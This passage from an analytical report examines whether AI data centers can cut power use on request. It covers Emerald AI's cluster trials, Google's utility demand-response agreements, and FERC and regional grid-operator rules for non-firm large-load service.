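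How impressive this is depends on how much loss the tags allowed. The team used four mixes of training, fine-tuning and inference jobs with fairly small open models. The table's last column shows the average loss the tags allowed, weighted by the number of chips.

| Mix | Chips on training and fine-tuning | Chips on inference | Chips on jobs that could not slow down | Output the whole cluster was allowed to lose |
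|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 | 48 | 48 | 36% |
| 2 | 144 | 112 | 112 | 25% |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 0 | 35% |
| 4 | 224 | 32 | 32 | 38% |

In every mix, the cluster could lose at least a quarter of its output without breaking a limit. Power caps usually reduce output by less than they reduce power, so a 25 percent power cut should fit fairly comfortably within most of these limits. The second mix was the hardest because the whole cut had to come from the 144 chips running flexible jobs. If all the chips drew the same power beforehand, those 144 had to cut theirs by about 44 percent.

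The trial had other advantages that a commercial operator would lack. Emerald AI had measured each job's response to power limits in advance. It chose the tags with its industry partners, so no paying customer had to accept a slowdown. The 25 percent cut covers only the chips' power, as measured by their own sensors, and excludes cooling and the rest of the servers. An A100 typically draws up to 400 W, so the chips would have drawn at most about 102 kW, and the cut would have been at most about 26 kW.

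In its June 2026 slides, Emerald AI reports a 40 percent cut for the Phoenix trial. That figure may refer to one of the other experiments, but the paper reports a 25 percent cut for the utility events.

### The London trial

The London trial used fewer chips but was a harder test. For five days in December 2025, Conductor controlled 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips at a data center of the cloud company Nebius. The chips and their supporting equipment drew about 130 kW. National Grid and EPRI sent instructions through an online portal, and some took effect immediately. A scheduler picked jobs at random and started a new one whenever chips became free. Conductor had no advance information about which jobs would run or which instructions it would receive.

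*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026), the participants' own report, lists fine-tuning jobs with open models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) adds batch inference to the list. The test did not include live chat.

| Test | Power cut | Response time or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise signal | 30% | Reached in 30 to 40 seconds |
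| Deeper surprise signal | 40% | Reached in 60 to 80 seconds |
| Half-time of a football match | 35% | Held for 30 minutes |
| End of the match | 25% | Held for one hour |
| Later signals on a day with four events | 30% or more | Held for two to three hours each |
| Long period of low wind | 10% | Held for more than ten hours |

The response times are ranges because accounts of the trial differ slightly. The football tests replayed the rise in British electricity demand when viewers switched on their kettles during a 2021 match between England and Germany. In another test, the cluster adjusted its power every five minutes to follow the carbon intensity of Britain's electricity.

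Conductor met every target in the trial, which the full report says had 22 events containing more than 200 targets for power levels and ramp rates. Some summaries overstate the trial's size. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, for example, counts more than 200 simulated grid events. National Grid also mentions cuts of up to 40 percent and requests lasting up to ten hours, but the ten-hour cut was only 10 percent.

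The main figure for the effect on jobs, that those with the highest priority kept 98.8 percent of their normal output, also appears to come from the ten-hour run. This is a good result, though slightly below the "100% performance" for critical work that Sivaram described to Blum. It is little evidence of how a 40 percent cut would affect the important jobs, since that leaves much less power for them once the others have stopped.

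One surprise signal simulated the power failure of August 2019, when Britain lost 1.38 GW of generation within seconds and automatic protection disconnected 1.1 million customers. The cluster's 40-second response is probably too slow to stop the first fall in grid frequency, although the participants compare it to the speed of industrial batteries, which can respond in under a second. Cutting demand at that speed would be more useful for helping the grid recover or relieving an overloaded line.

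The measurements were better than in Phoenix because Nebius supplied readings from rack meters, some every 20 seconds, to check the estimates based on the chips. In NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam*, Steve Smith of National Grid says the trial went beyond the earlier US trials because it covered all the computing equipment. The test still did not include cooling.

### Virginia, Chicago and Oregon

In the most detailed of the remaining trials, Williams and colleagues moved chat-style requests from one city to another, using two identical Oracle clusters in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. Each cluster had 80 Nvidia H100 chips and a 60 kW power supply. During a winter peak on Dominion Energy's grid, they took some of the Ashburn chips out of service and capped the rest at 375 W, a little over half their rated power. The Ashburn cluster reduced its power use over 15 minutes and held the limit for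 three hours.

About 10 percent of the requests moved to Chicago, where power rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first word of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds, which a user would not notice. The paper calls this live inference traffic, but a testing tool generated the requests. Chicago had spare chips to switch on, which an operator might not have on a busy day.

Another trial, in Chicago, ran what Emerald AI's slides call "shielded / unknown workloads" on 80 H100 chips. This presumably means Conductor had no information about what the jobs were doing. That would make it a useful test, since cloud companies often rent chips to customers whose work they cannot inspect. A search found no published measurements from the trial.

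There are also no detailed results from the trial in Hillsboro, Oregon, which Emerald AI ran with Nvidia, EPRI and the utility Portland General Electric. The slides list 144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and "real workloads" for this trial, and Emerald AI reports that the cluster responded precisely to the utility's signals.

The sixth demonstration is harder to identify. Emerald AI counted five in June 2026. It gave the same number in its August funding announcement, according to OneStop ESG's *Emerald AI Raises $150M to Turn Data Centers Into Grid-Flexible Assets*. Sivaram counted six in September. The sixth may be a pilot at an Nvidia data center in Santa Clara, which NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* describes as a project with Silicon Valley Power.

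### Small clusters and interested partners

The five identified trials used at most 736 chips in total, and fewer if the same Chicago cluster was used in two of them. The data center planned for Manassas, Virginia, would have about 25,000 chips and draw 96 MW, roughly 740 times as much power as the London cluster. The London participants write that "130 kW is a pilot" and say cooling is the main new difficulty at larger scale, because power, airflow and cooling have to stay in balance across thousands of chips.

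The mix of jobs may be a bigger problem. In London, Conductor protected high-priority work by slowing lower-priority work on the same cluster. A site that devotes all its chips to one large training run has no lower-priority work to slow down, and none of the published trials tested such a site.

The largest cut in London was 40 percent. The grid's worst hours would require cuts of 90 percent or more, so these trials are not evidence that Conductor could replace batteries or generators.

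Most of the people who reported the results had a stake in them. The Phoenix paper has 15 authors, ten of whom worked at Emerald AI. The others came from Nvidia, Salt River Project and EPRI. Salt River Project's president, David Rousseau, is an adviser to Emerald AI. Databricks helped design the Phoenix workloads, and its chief AI scientist, Jonathan Frankle, is an investor in Emerald AI. The London paper has 19 authors, 13 of whom worked at Emerald AI, and National Grid is also an investor in the company.

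The Phoenix results later appeared in *Nature Energy*, so outside reviewers have examined the methods, though reviewers rarely have access to the equipment. EPRI, which has no reported stake in Emerald AI, helped choose the London signals. Its involvement and Nebius's meter readings together provide the best outside check on Conductor so far. We found no report of anyone repeating a trial without Emerald AI.

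### The Manassas data center

The Manassas project is meant to show that the approach works at commercial scale. Digital Realty is building the 96 MW site, and Nvidia will operate it with its Vera Rubin chips. The partners have called it Aurora, Project DS9 and the Vera Rubin AI Factory Research Center. "AI factory" is Nvidia's term for an AI data center.

Emerald AI (2025) announced the site as the first built to a new reference design and certification standard for flexible AI data centers. EPRI is to test it with simulated emergencies, such as a spike in demand during a heat wave or a sudden drop in renewable power, and check that the most important training and inference continue. PJM and Dominion Energy are also involved in the testing. NVIDIA wants to use the site to validate a blueprint for campuses of a gigawatt or more.

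Latitude Media's *How the world's first flexible AI factory will work* (2025), by Emerald AI adviser Arushi Sharma Frank, describes the planned controls. Emerald AI's software will receive information about the grid and send instructions to both the building's management system and the software that runs the chips. This would let the operator coordinate cooling and computing while cutting power use, which the smaller trials did not attempt.

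A successful test would show that a large site can reduce its power on request, but not necessarily that a utility will connect such a site sooner. The 2025 announcement does not mention a faster or larger connection for Manassas in return for its flexibility, and the grid operator does not have to depend on the power reduction in a simulated emergency.

The project is running late. S&P Global (2025) reported that the partners expected to open in the first half of 2026 when they announced the project in October 2025. By June 2026, Emerald AI's slides gave the opening date as the second half of the year, and in September Sivaram wrote that the site would start "later this year". *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review from October, still describes the project's tests as plans. By early December 2026, there was no report that the data center had opened.

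### The agreement with six energy companies

In March 2026, Nvidia and Emerald AI announced that they would work with AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra on flexible data centers. Most of the six are large power producers. Nscale is developing a campus in West Virginia that is planned to have 2 GW of its own generation at first and 8 GW later.

The companies plan to evaluate ways to generate power for data centers built to Nvidia's design, including sites that start on their own generation and connect to the grid later. Nvidia's announcement says they "intend to identify and advance project opportunities", but it does not commit them to a number of megawatts, a list of sites or a date.

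The companies also differ on what the grid lacks. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, said, "We don't have a supply problem — we have a peak problem", which is close to AEMA's argument. John Ketchum, who runs NextEra, said the country needs more generation "now more than ever". He also wants new technology to help connect demand quickly, but NextEra builds power plants, so it has less to gain from making better use of existing ones.

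Conductor would work differently at many of these sites. In Phoenix and London, it could only slow or move computing, whereas a campus with its own power plant could draw less from the grid by generating more power, without changing its computing. Such projects could give utilities large flexible customers but provide little new evidence of how flexible AI computing itself can be.

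## Google's demand-response agreements

Emerald AI's trials used a few hundred chips at a time. Google works on a much larger scale, and says that agreements with five US utilities allow it to cut about 1 GW of demand when power is short. Sivaram offers this as proof that AI data centers can be flexible, and writes that Google "runs" the portfolio. Terrell (2026), Google's head of advanced energy, was more careful when he announced the figure on 19 March 2026. He wrote in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that the company had "signed" 1 GW and built it into long-term contracts. At least a third of that capacity is for a data center that has not opened.

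### From video processing to machine learning

In 2023 Google introduced a tool that lowers a data center's power use by moving computing to other times and places, according to Latitude Media's *In Michigan, Google is funding 2 GW of clean power*. At first the tool moved only work that could wait, such as processing YouTube videos. Google's *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* says the company has used this method in Belgium, with Centrica Energy and the grid operator Elia, and in Taiwan, with the state power company.

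Google extended the method to machine learning in 2024, when it reduced the power its machine-learning workloads used during three grid events for the Omaha Public Power District in Nebraska. In August 2025 it announced its first demand-response agreements covering machine learning, with Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). By March 2026 it had added agreements with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy in Michigan.

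Google's announcements don't list the workloads it won't slow. In its 2025 post, Google says only that Search, Maps and cloud customers in essential industries such as healthcare need high reliability, which limits how flexible a site can be.

### The five agreements

| Utility | Site | Cut Google can make | Known reward for cutting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I&M | Fort Wayne, Indiana | Not announced | Discounted rates | Approved April 2026 |
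| TVA | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Announced August 2025 |
| Entergy Arkansas | West Memphis, up to 600 MW | Not announced | Not announced | Service due to start February 2027 |
| Minnesota Power | Hermantown | Redacted | None in the public text | Filed March 2026 |
| DTE | Van Buren Township, 1 GW | 350 MW | Not announced | Approved October 2026, service due to start December 2027 |

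Neither of Google's posts specifies how much notice Google would receive before a cut, the maximum hours of cuts per year, or a price. The utilities' filings and local reporting provide some of the missing details.

Under its Indiana contract with I&M, Google will reduce its demand at peak times by shifting non-urgent computing, particularly machine learning, and will transfer accredited clean-energy capacity to the utility, according to New Project Media's *Google to provide demand response services on machine learning*. Burke (2026) reports in *Regulators Approve Google, I&M Deal Tied To Fort Wayne Data Center* that I&M will charge Google discounted rates when it cuts back. Google presumably values the power supply for its new campus more than the discount, since electricity costs so little compared with the computing it powers.

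The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal power company that sets its own rates, so its agreement with Google does not go through a state commission as the others do. Google has announced little about the agreement except that it covers machine learning.

In Arkansas, Entergy (2026) promises "a program to reduce data center power use during peak hours" but does not describe it. A newspaper obtained a state commission memo on the contract. Axios' *Google will pay $716M for data center power* (2026) summarizes the memo's figures, which include $83 million in minimum demand payments and a ramp to 600 MW by October 2029. Entergy Arkansas called the release of confidential information improper.

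The most informative document is Minnesota Power's *Petition for Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026). Google is to provide an increasing amount of demand response, with a target of "up to" a specified number of kilowatts by a specified year, but the public version redacts both figures. The parties signed the contract in February without settling how the demand response would work, and agreed to "work upon the method and terms" later.

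Google may not have to slow any computing in Minnesota. If the utility agrees, the contract allows Google to substitute anything that earns the same capacity credits from MISO, the regional grid operator, presumably including a battery or cuts by other customers. The clause may exist partly because of the work planned for the site. Minnesota Power says the data center will support Search, Maps, YouTube and Workspace, and Google names Search and Maps as services that limit its flexibility.

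**Michigan.** Google's agreement with DTE is the only one with a published size. A Google spokesperson told Latitude Media that the 1 GW campus would have 350 MW of demand response. Planet Detroit reports that DTE intends to use this capacity on "peak event days".

Google also counts flexibility as a resource when it describes the Michigan campus to the public. Michigan Public (2026) quotes the company as saying that 2.7 GW of "new resources for the grid" will serve the site. Solar power accounts for 1.6 GW, batteries for 0.48 GW and other clean-power contracts for 0.3 GW, for a total of about 2.4 GW. The figure reaches 2.7 GW only if it includes the 350 MW that Google has promised not to use.

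Shannon Fisk of the environmental law group Earthjustice, who represents the Sierra Club in the case, expects the campus to need about 200 MW of additional capacity even with the solar farms and batteries.

### How a promised cut counts as capacity

Listing 350 MW of reduced demand among power sources is similar to what capacity planners do. For example, a utility that takes on a 500 MW data center and has to hold 10 percent in reserve needs 550 MW of accredited capacity. If the data center promises to cut its demand by 150 MW at peak times, and the grid operator gives full credit for the promise, the utility needs only 400 MW from power plants and batteries.

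In its petition, Minnesota Power combines credits from 400 MW of new batteries, 300 MW of new wind power and Google's demand response to cover the data center's demand and reserve requirement. Under Kahrl and Frick's distinction, Google's arrangement is demand response rather than non-firm service.

Terrell writes that demand response helps new data centers "connect more rapidly" because it can fill the gap until new generation and storage are ready. This plausibly supports AEMA's argument about speed where a region is short of power plants. But demand response doesn't help where a line or transformer is too small, unless planners also agree to study the site at its reduced demand. In Minnesota, Google is still paying for all the transmission upgrades needed to serve the data center.

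The public documents don't show how much sooner any of the five sites will connect because of its flexibility. The timetables are fairly short. DTE expects to start service about 21 months after it filed the contracts, according to Argus Media's *Google, DTE deal hints at new power framework* (2026), and the Arkansas site is due to receive power about 16 months after Google announced it. But Google is also paying for large solar and battery projects in both states, which could have helped shorten these timetables.

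### What the gigawatt means

The 1 GW is the total of the demand cuts in Google's contracts, several of which still needed approval when Google announced the figure. Indiana's commission approved the I&M agreement six weeks after the announcement. Minnesota Power filed its petition a week after the announcement, and the state commission took comments until 28 August (Minnesota Public Utilities Commission, *Notice of Comment Period*, 2026). Michigan's commission approved the DTE contracts on 1 October (Allnutt, *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*, 2026).

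Only a small part of the gigawatt could be available today. The 350 MW in Michigan cannot be available before the campus opens, and if the cut is a share of the site's computing, it will not reach its full size until the campus is complete in late 2028. The Arkansas and Minnesota sites are not open yet either. Any capacity available now would therefore have to come from the agreements with I&M and TVA, whose shares are unknown. Harder's report that Google had "committed" 1 GW is more accurate than Sivaram's statement that Google runs it.

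No single grid operator can call on the whole amount, either. DTE, Minnesota Power and Entergy Arkansas are in MISO, I&M is in PJM, and TVA manages its own system. A cut in Minnesota would not directly relieve a shortage in Virginia. Moving computing between regions makes the total even less certain, since a job that Google moves from Michigan to Indiana adds to demand in Indiana.

Terrell doesn't say what share of Google's total demand the gigawatt represents. The 350 MW at the Michigan campus is 35 percent of that site's contracted demand. If the other sites could cut by the same share, a gigawatt of cuts would require data centers with roughly 2.9 GW of contracted demand.

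A 35 percent cut is close to the deepest cuts in Emerald AI's London trial. Li's Alibaba record suggests that a mixed fleet could not cut that much. Google may be able to do so at a campus used mostly for AI training, or it may also use batteries. But to meet AEMA's national figure, 100 GW of new data centers would have to cut more than 90 GW in the worst hours, and Google's contracts cover about 1 percent of that.

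### Evidence from actual events

In its announcements, Google describes cutting machine-learning demand for a US utility only during the three events in Omaha. It calls the demonstration successful, but its post doesn't include how many megawatts it cut, how long the cuts lasted, how quickly it responded, or what happened to the computing jobs. Google has used its older method in regular partnerships with grid companies in Belgium and Taiwan, but gives no figures for those either.

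Emerald AI has published detailed measurements from clusters of about 100 kW, while Google has published almost none, though its contracts are several thousand times larger. Google probably has better data than anyone else on how a large site behaves when it reduces its power use. Its utilities will get some of that data once the sites are running, but how much the utilities will make public is uncertain. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Data Centers* says companies may be allowed to keep demand estimates, construction timelines and non-standard rates secret.

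### Paying other customers to cut

In June 2026 Google agreed to fund 100 MW of cuts in demand by other electricity users on the PJM grid. Google's global head of data center energy explained that the company has worked to make its own data centers flexible, but that paying other customers to shift their use is often faster and cheaper (Lutz, 2026, *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant*).

The program is a virtual power plant, a network of homes and businesses whose demand an operator can control with software. Voltus, one of AEMA's launch partners, runs it. *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid* (St. John, 2026) reports that the two companies raised their target to 1 GW in October. This gigawatt is separate from the one in Google's utility agreements, and Voltus still has to sign up many of the customers needed to reach it.

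Google is also funding a smaller program with Pacific Gas & Electric in California. Martucci (2026), in *Google bankrolls PG&E virtual power plant*, describes it as a proof of concept for privately funded capacity.

The Voltus deal is some of the best evidence on what flexible computing costs, because Google can either pay other customers to cut their power use or slow its own computing, and it knows the price of each. A shop loses little by turning down its air conditioning for two hours, while idling AI chips gives up thousands of dollars in revenue per megawatt-hour saved, at the rents given earlier. A company with that choice will naturally pay for the cheaper cuts first, and slow its own computing only where other customers cannot provide what the grid needs.

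Thousands of small cuts in electricity use across PJM reduce the need for power plants, but they do little for a weak local line or the transformer that feeds a particular data center. When that local equipment is the constraint, the data center has to reduce its own draw or use its own batteries and generators.

Paying other customers to cut their electricity use could become expensive if many developers try it. Howland (2026) reports in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW* that demand-response revenue in PJM rose 240 percent in a year, to $523.6 million in 2025. Higher prices should attract more homes and businesses, but developers will buy the easiest cuts first.

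### What common rules would change for Google

Google has so far negotiated with one utility at a time, and most of the contracts then go through a state commission. The Indiana case took nine months. In Michigan, DTE asked for a decision by 10 September and got one three weeks after that date. Attorney General Dana Nessel has since petitioned for a rehearing, according to The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE's Google data center contracts* (2026).

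Standard terms for flexibility would shorten some of this work and give Google a firmer idea of what each promised megawatt is worth. The Minnesota contract requires both sides to adapt if MISO changes its capacity rules, so Google cannot be sure how much credit the same cut in power use will earn in ten years.

But common rules would not settle the main dispute in Michigan, which is over Google's payment terms. DTE's contracts require Google to pay each month for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand. In testimony described in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal* (2026), Nessel's office asked for a 90 percent minimum and higher exit fees, to protect other customers if Google uses less power than planned or leaves early. Even if the data center can cut its demand on hot afternoons, it could still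 close after eight years.

Common rules would also reduce Google's lead. Its current terms are largely secret, and a competitor has to negotiate its own from scratch. A published tariff would offer the competitor the same deal. Google's support for AEMA suggests it expects to gain more from flexible connections in new places than it would lose by sharing these terms.

### Could other operators do the same?

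The contracts are not unusual. Kearney notes that utilities have long paid manufacturers and cryptocurrency miners to cut their electricity use at peak times. Other data center operators may have less control over their computing work than Google does. Google trains its own models and processes its own videos on servers it owns and schedules, so it can decide which jobs will wait. It also has many sites to move jobs between.

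A cloud company that rents out chips needs its customers to agree to delays, and a landlord that leases whole buildings has even less control because its tenants run the servers. These companies could still cut their grid demand with batteries and generators, but Google's experience with shifting computing is weak evidence of whether they could use software instead.

Google's advantage may shrink as its workloads change. Latitude Media cites skeptics who expect large cloud companies to become less willing to pause computing as AI shifts from training to inference. Google's contracts in Michigan and Arkansas run for 20 years, so it has promised to cut power use from workloads it cannot yet predict. If those workloads prove hard to interrupt, Google can afford to buy batteries or pay other customers to cut their use instead. A smaller developer with one site and the same contract might have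 to switch off its chips.

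## What regulators and grid operators are prepared to offer

AEMA's third premise is that regulators and utilities can offer flexible data centers faster connections on standard terms, whereas Google made its agreements one utility at a time. Evidence for the premise grew during 2026. SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, has had a non-firm service for large loads since July. In November, SPP and the five other operators under FERC's authority filed new rules for large loads, and at least five of the six plans include non-firm service. But the reported terms differ widely. A data center might be curtailed for fewer than a hundred hours a year in New England and, if one reported figure is right, for thousands in SPP's territory.

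### FERC's six orders

The federal effort began on 23 October 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the earliest formal stage of a federal rule. Wright wanted FERC to standardize the procedures and agreements for connecting large loads to the transmission system. He also proposed that engineers study a large load together with any power plant at the same connection point, since the pair may need fewer upgrades than either would alone. The public submitted more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026).

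On 18 June 2026, FERC issued six orders, one for each regional grid operator it regulates, instead of a national rule. The orders cover PJM, SPP, MISO, and the operators in New York, California and New England. Their docket numbers run from EL26-67 for PJM to EL26-72 for New England.

These are "show cause" orders under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC investigate a utility's rates and rules without waiting for a complaint. Each operator had to defend its tariff, the rulebook and price list it keeps on file with FERC, or explain how it would change it. In the New England order, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the commission finds that the tariff "appears to be unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory or preferential" because it lacks provisions on five subjects:

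1. How a customer applies for transmission service for a large load, how engineers study the request, and how the site must operate afterwards.
2. What the network upgrades cost, and how to keep that cost from shifting to other customers.
3. Loads that share a site with a power plant.
4. Transmission services for customers that can limit their use of the grid, including flexible large loads.
5. Power plants that serve a large load close by.

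FERC would define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. In the order, a large load counts as flexible if it can draw less power from the grid when conditions require it and agrees to do so. The definition has no minimum size or duration for the cut, so each operator can propose its own.

Sivaram wrote that FERC had ordered the operators to accommodate such loads, which was slightly premature because the findings are preliminary and an operator was free to argue that its existing rules were good enough. But Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, calling this "a statement of duty" rather than a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

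### Three services that began in PJM

FERC already had a model for serving customers that limit their use of the grid. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers and other loads that connect directly to a power plant, on the plant's side of the grid connection. According to the National Law Review, PJM had to add three transmission services for these loads, and FERC largely upheld the order when asked to reconsider. Slides from ISO-NE, the New England grid operator, list the same three services among those FERC now wants for flexible loads that aren't next to a power plant.

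- **Interim non-firm service.** The customer connects early and accepts curtailment until the utility finishes the network upgrades.
- **Firm contract demand.** The customer buys firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts and undertakes not to draw more.
- **Non-firm contract demand.** The customer can draw up to a fixed number of megawatts, but the operator may curtail it.

The 500 MW campus in the earlier example could use these services in two ways. It could take interim service for the 200 MW that the grid cannot yet guarantee, then become an ordinary firm customer when the upgrade is ready in the sixth year. Or it could buy 300 MW of firm contract demand and take the other 200 MW as permanently non-firm, so that the upgrade would not be needed. AEMA wants credit for avoided upgrades, and only the second arrangement avoids one. Under interim service, the utility still builds the upgrade,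 but the data center can open before it is finished.

### What FERC left open

FERC did not adopt a single national set of rules, as Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight point out. The orders also do not cover the Southeast or most of the West, which have no regional grid operator. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, wrote that a national rulemaking remains possible, according to Steptoe's *Accelerating grid access for large loads*.

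The orders also do not specify who may request these services. Transmission tariffs are open to an "eligible customer", usually a utility or power supplier, and Steptoe notes that each region's tariff will determine whether a data center qualifies. In much of the country, a data center buys its electricity from a local monopoly, which arranges transmission for it.

Federal and state regulators each control part of the bargain, as Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains. FERC claims exclusive authority over transmission service for large loads, the related studies and the resulting network upgrades. States keep control of the terms on which a data center buys power, who may sell it, and the project's siting and construction. A utility could therefore obtain non-firm transmission service for a data center while the state-approved retail contract still promised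 firm power. The data center would get the intended deal only if the two sets of terms matched.

On 9 October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large loads that did not have matching new generation. The rejected parts included an interim service and rules requiring customers to "bring your own new capacity". The commission said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

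The rejected plan somewhat resembles AEMA's bargain, since it would have let data centers connect before the region had enough power for them and cut their supply in a shortage. But PJM's test was whether a customer had brought a power plant, while AEMA wants customers to choose curtailment in return for a faster connection. FERC had approved SPP's curtailable service four months earlier, so it evidently doesn't object to curtailment itself. The decision suggests that a grid operator has a weaker legal position when the shortage is of power plants, which are largely under state authority, than when it is of transmission lines.

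### SPP's conditional service

SPP's Conditional High Impact Large Load Service is the closest existing example of the bargain. FERC approved it in June 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). A large load gets non-firm transmission service for up to seven years while the utility builds the upgrades needed for firm service. *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (Howland, 2026) describes it as a way for data centers to get online quickly, with the risk that SPP cuts their service when grid conditions are tight.

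Besides offering earlier power, SPP has shortened the wait for a decision on a large load. In January, FERC accepted an SPP study process that is supposed to support a decision within 90 days, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

Seven years covers the five to seven years that Brancucci and colleagues assume a major upgrade takes. Unlike in the arrangement AEMA describes, the customer's flexibility is temporary and the utility still builds the upgrade. A developer could rent batteries or accept some lost computing for a few years and then stop being flexible. This makes the service easier for developers to accept, but it saves the grid little in the end.

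SPP was also a fairly easy place to start. Climate Solutions Law reports that power suppliers in SPP's eastern area had about 5.8 GW more accredited capacity than its rules required for summer 2026. A data center there may be waiting mainly for power lines, and non-firm service suits that problem well. PJM is short of both power lines and power plants, so it would have to curtail data centers because of either shortage.

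The service is too new to have much of a track record. A customer that requested a study on the first day would have received its answer around the end of September, after the summer peak. SPP is already working on changes to the service, including a minimum speed at which a site must reduce its demand. In July, SPP was also developing a separate service for loads that respond to prices, which it planned to file by mid-November.

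### The November filings

The operators' answers to the June orders were originally due on 17 August, but FERC allowed more time. All six filed proposals between 13 and 19 November rather than simply defend their old rules, according to Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*.

Three items in the table came before November: SPP's study process, SPP's seven-year conditional service and a MISO fast track. Howland (2026) reported the MISO fast track in early October in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*.

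| Operator | Study time | Non-firm service | What triggers a cut | Cost rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 12 months, in a joint study with power plants | Interim service and non-firm contract demand | An instruction from PJM, with five minutes to comply | Earlier and stricter financial requirements; states can see which upgrade costs large loads cause |
| MISO | 120 days for loads above 200 MW with new generation in the same zone | Yes | Price above $100/MWh | $250,000 application fee; customer-funded upgrades, even if the site is never built |
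| SPP | 90 days | Up to seven years | Price above $25/MWh | Regional funding for upgrades limited to $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less |
| New York | Not reported | Yes | Price above $200/MWh | Not reported |
| New England | 90 days, or longer for complex cases | Interim and non-firm contract demand | Local price above $250/MWh | $50,000 fee and $150,000 study deposit |
| California | Not reported | Not reported | No price trigger reported | Not reported |

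Some of these figures are better supported than others. The New England row comes from the operator's own summary, as reported in Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), from the operator's news site PJM Inside Lines, describes most of PJM's terms. The price triggers for SPP, MISO and New York, the five-minute rule in PJM, and the cost rules for MISO and SPP come from Gayed's investor newsletter, which credits its comparison to Holland & Knight. Gayed's article promotes the shares of an equipment maker, so its figures need checking against the filings, though its New England trigger matches the operator's.

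The PJM plan would give flexible data centers new services but not priority in the queue. PJM says it will keep its "first-ready, first-served" principle, so a flexible customer would go through the same study as an equally prepared firm customer. The flexible customer would benefit after the study, when it could start drawing power before the upgrades are finished. Supporters disagreed earlier over whether to seek clear rules or a special lane, and PJM has proposed clear rules.

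A faster study and interim service save different amounts of time. American Transmission Company allows 6 to 18 months for planning and studies, so replacing all of that with a 90-day study would save 3 to 15 months. Construction takes another 18 to 60 months on the company's schedule, and interim service lets a data center run in the meantime. However, the data center can't open until its own transformer arrives, which may take two to four years. Interim service would bring the opening forward by three years if the transformer takes two years and the network upgrade five, but it would save no time if the transformer takes four years and the upgrade three.

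ISO-NE, New England's grid operator, has published the most complete offer. Firm service would require the customer to wait for all network upgrades and to bring new generating capacity. Interim service would last seven years or until the upgrades are ready, whichever is longer. ISO-NE would leave loads on interim and non-firm service out of the region's installed capacity requirement, the amount of generation its power suppliers have to secure. AEMA's bargain depends on this rule, which resembles the non-firm service that Kahrl and Frick outlined.

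New England is an odd place for the clearest offer, though, because it has few large data centers. ISO-NE had only a couple of hundred megawatts of large loads in formal study, according to a March presentation cited in FERC's order. PJM, which serves Northern Virginia, would start its new process in late 2027, and the first projects would finish it in 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026).

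### How a price trigger works

A regional grid operator calculates a wholesale price for each location on its network every few minutes. The price is roughly the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. It rises when the cheaper power plants are all running and the operator has to use more expensive ones. It also rises when the lines into an area are full, because only plants inside the area can then meet extra demand. A high price is therefore a sign of strain on the grid, and it can reveal local strain that doesn't show up in a region-wide measure of demand.

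Under New England's proposal, the operator would "re-dispatch", or cut, all or part of a non-firm load when its local price exceeds $250 per MWh. In effect, the data center would refuse to pay more than that for power. If serving a data center's 200 MW of non-firm load would require starting a plant that costs $300 per MWh, and a 40 MW cut would avoid this, the data center would presumably keep the other 160 MW. In a worse shortage, it could lose all 200 MW.

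The trigger does not depend on the value of the computing. At the chip rents given earlier, a data center earns more than $2,000 for each megawatt-hour it uses, so its owner would pay $250, or even $1,000, to keep running. With a trigger, the operator cuts the data center's load first, and other customers avoid the higher price. Without one, the data center could outbid other customers and keep using power in the hours when planners needed it to stop.

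### How rare the hours would be

ISO-NE says prices in its region currently exceed $250 in only about 1 percent of hours, according to Headwaters Wire. That is about 88 hours a year, comparable to the 85 hours in the Duke study's strictest case and somewhat more than the 40 to 70 hours for which on-site resources ran in the six-site PJM study. If a data center had to shut down fully for all 88 hours, at $3,000 of lost computing per MWh, it would lose about $264,000 per megawatt a year, compared with about $18 million in annual rent for that megawatt of chips. New England's trigger is therefore good evidence that curtailment can be rare.

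The 88 hours may be hard to cover with batteries, however. New England's longest runs of high prices tend to come in winter cold spells, when heating uses much of the natural gas that the region's pipelines can deliver. These spells can last for days. A data center with four-hour batteries could get through a summer evening, but it would need generators or a long pause in computing during a January cold spell.

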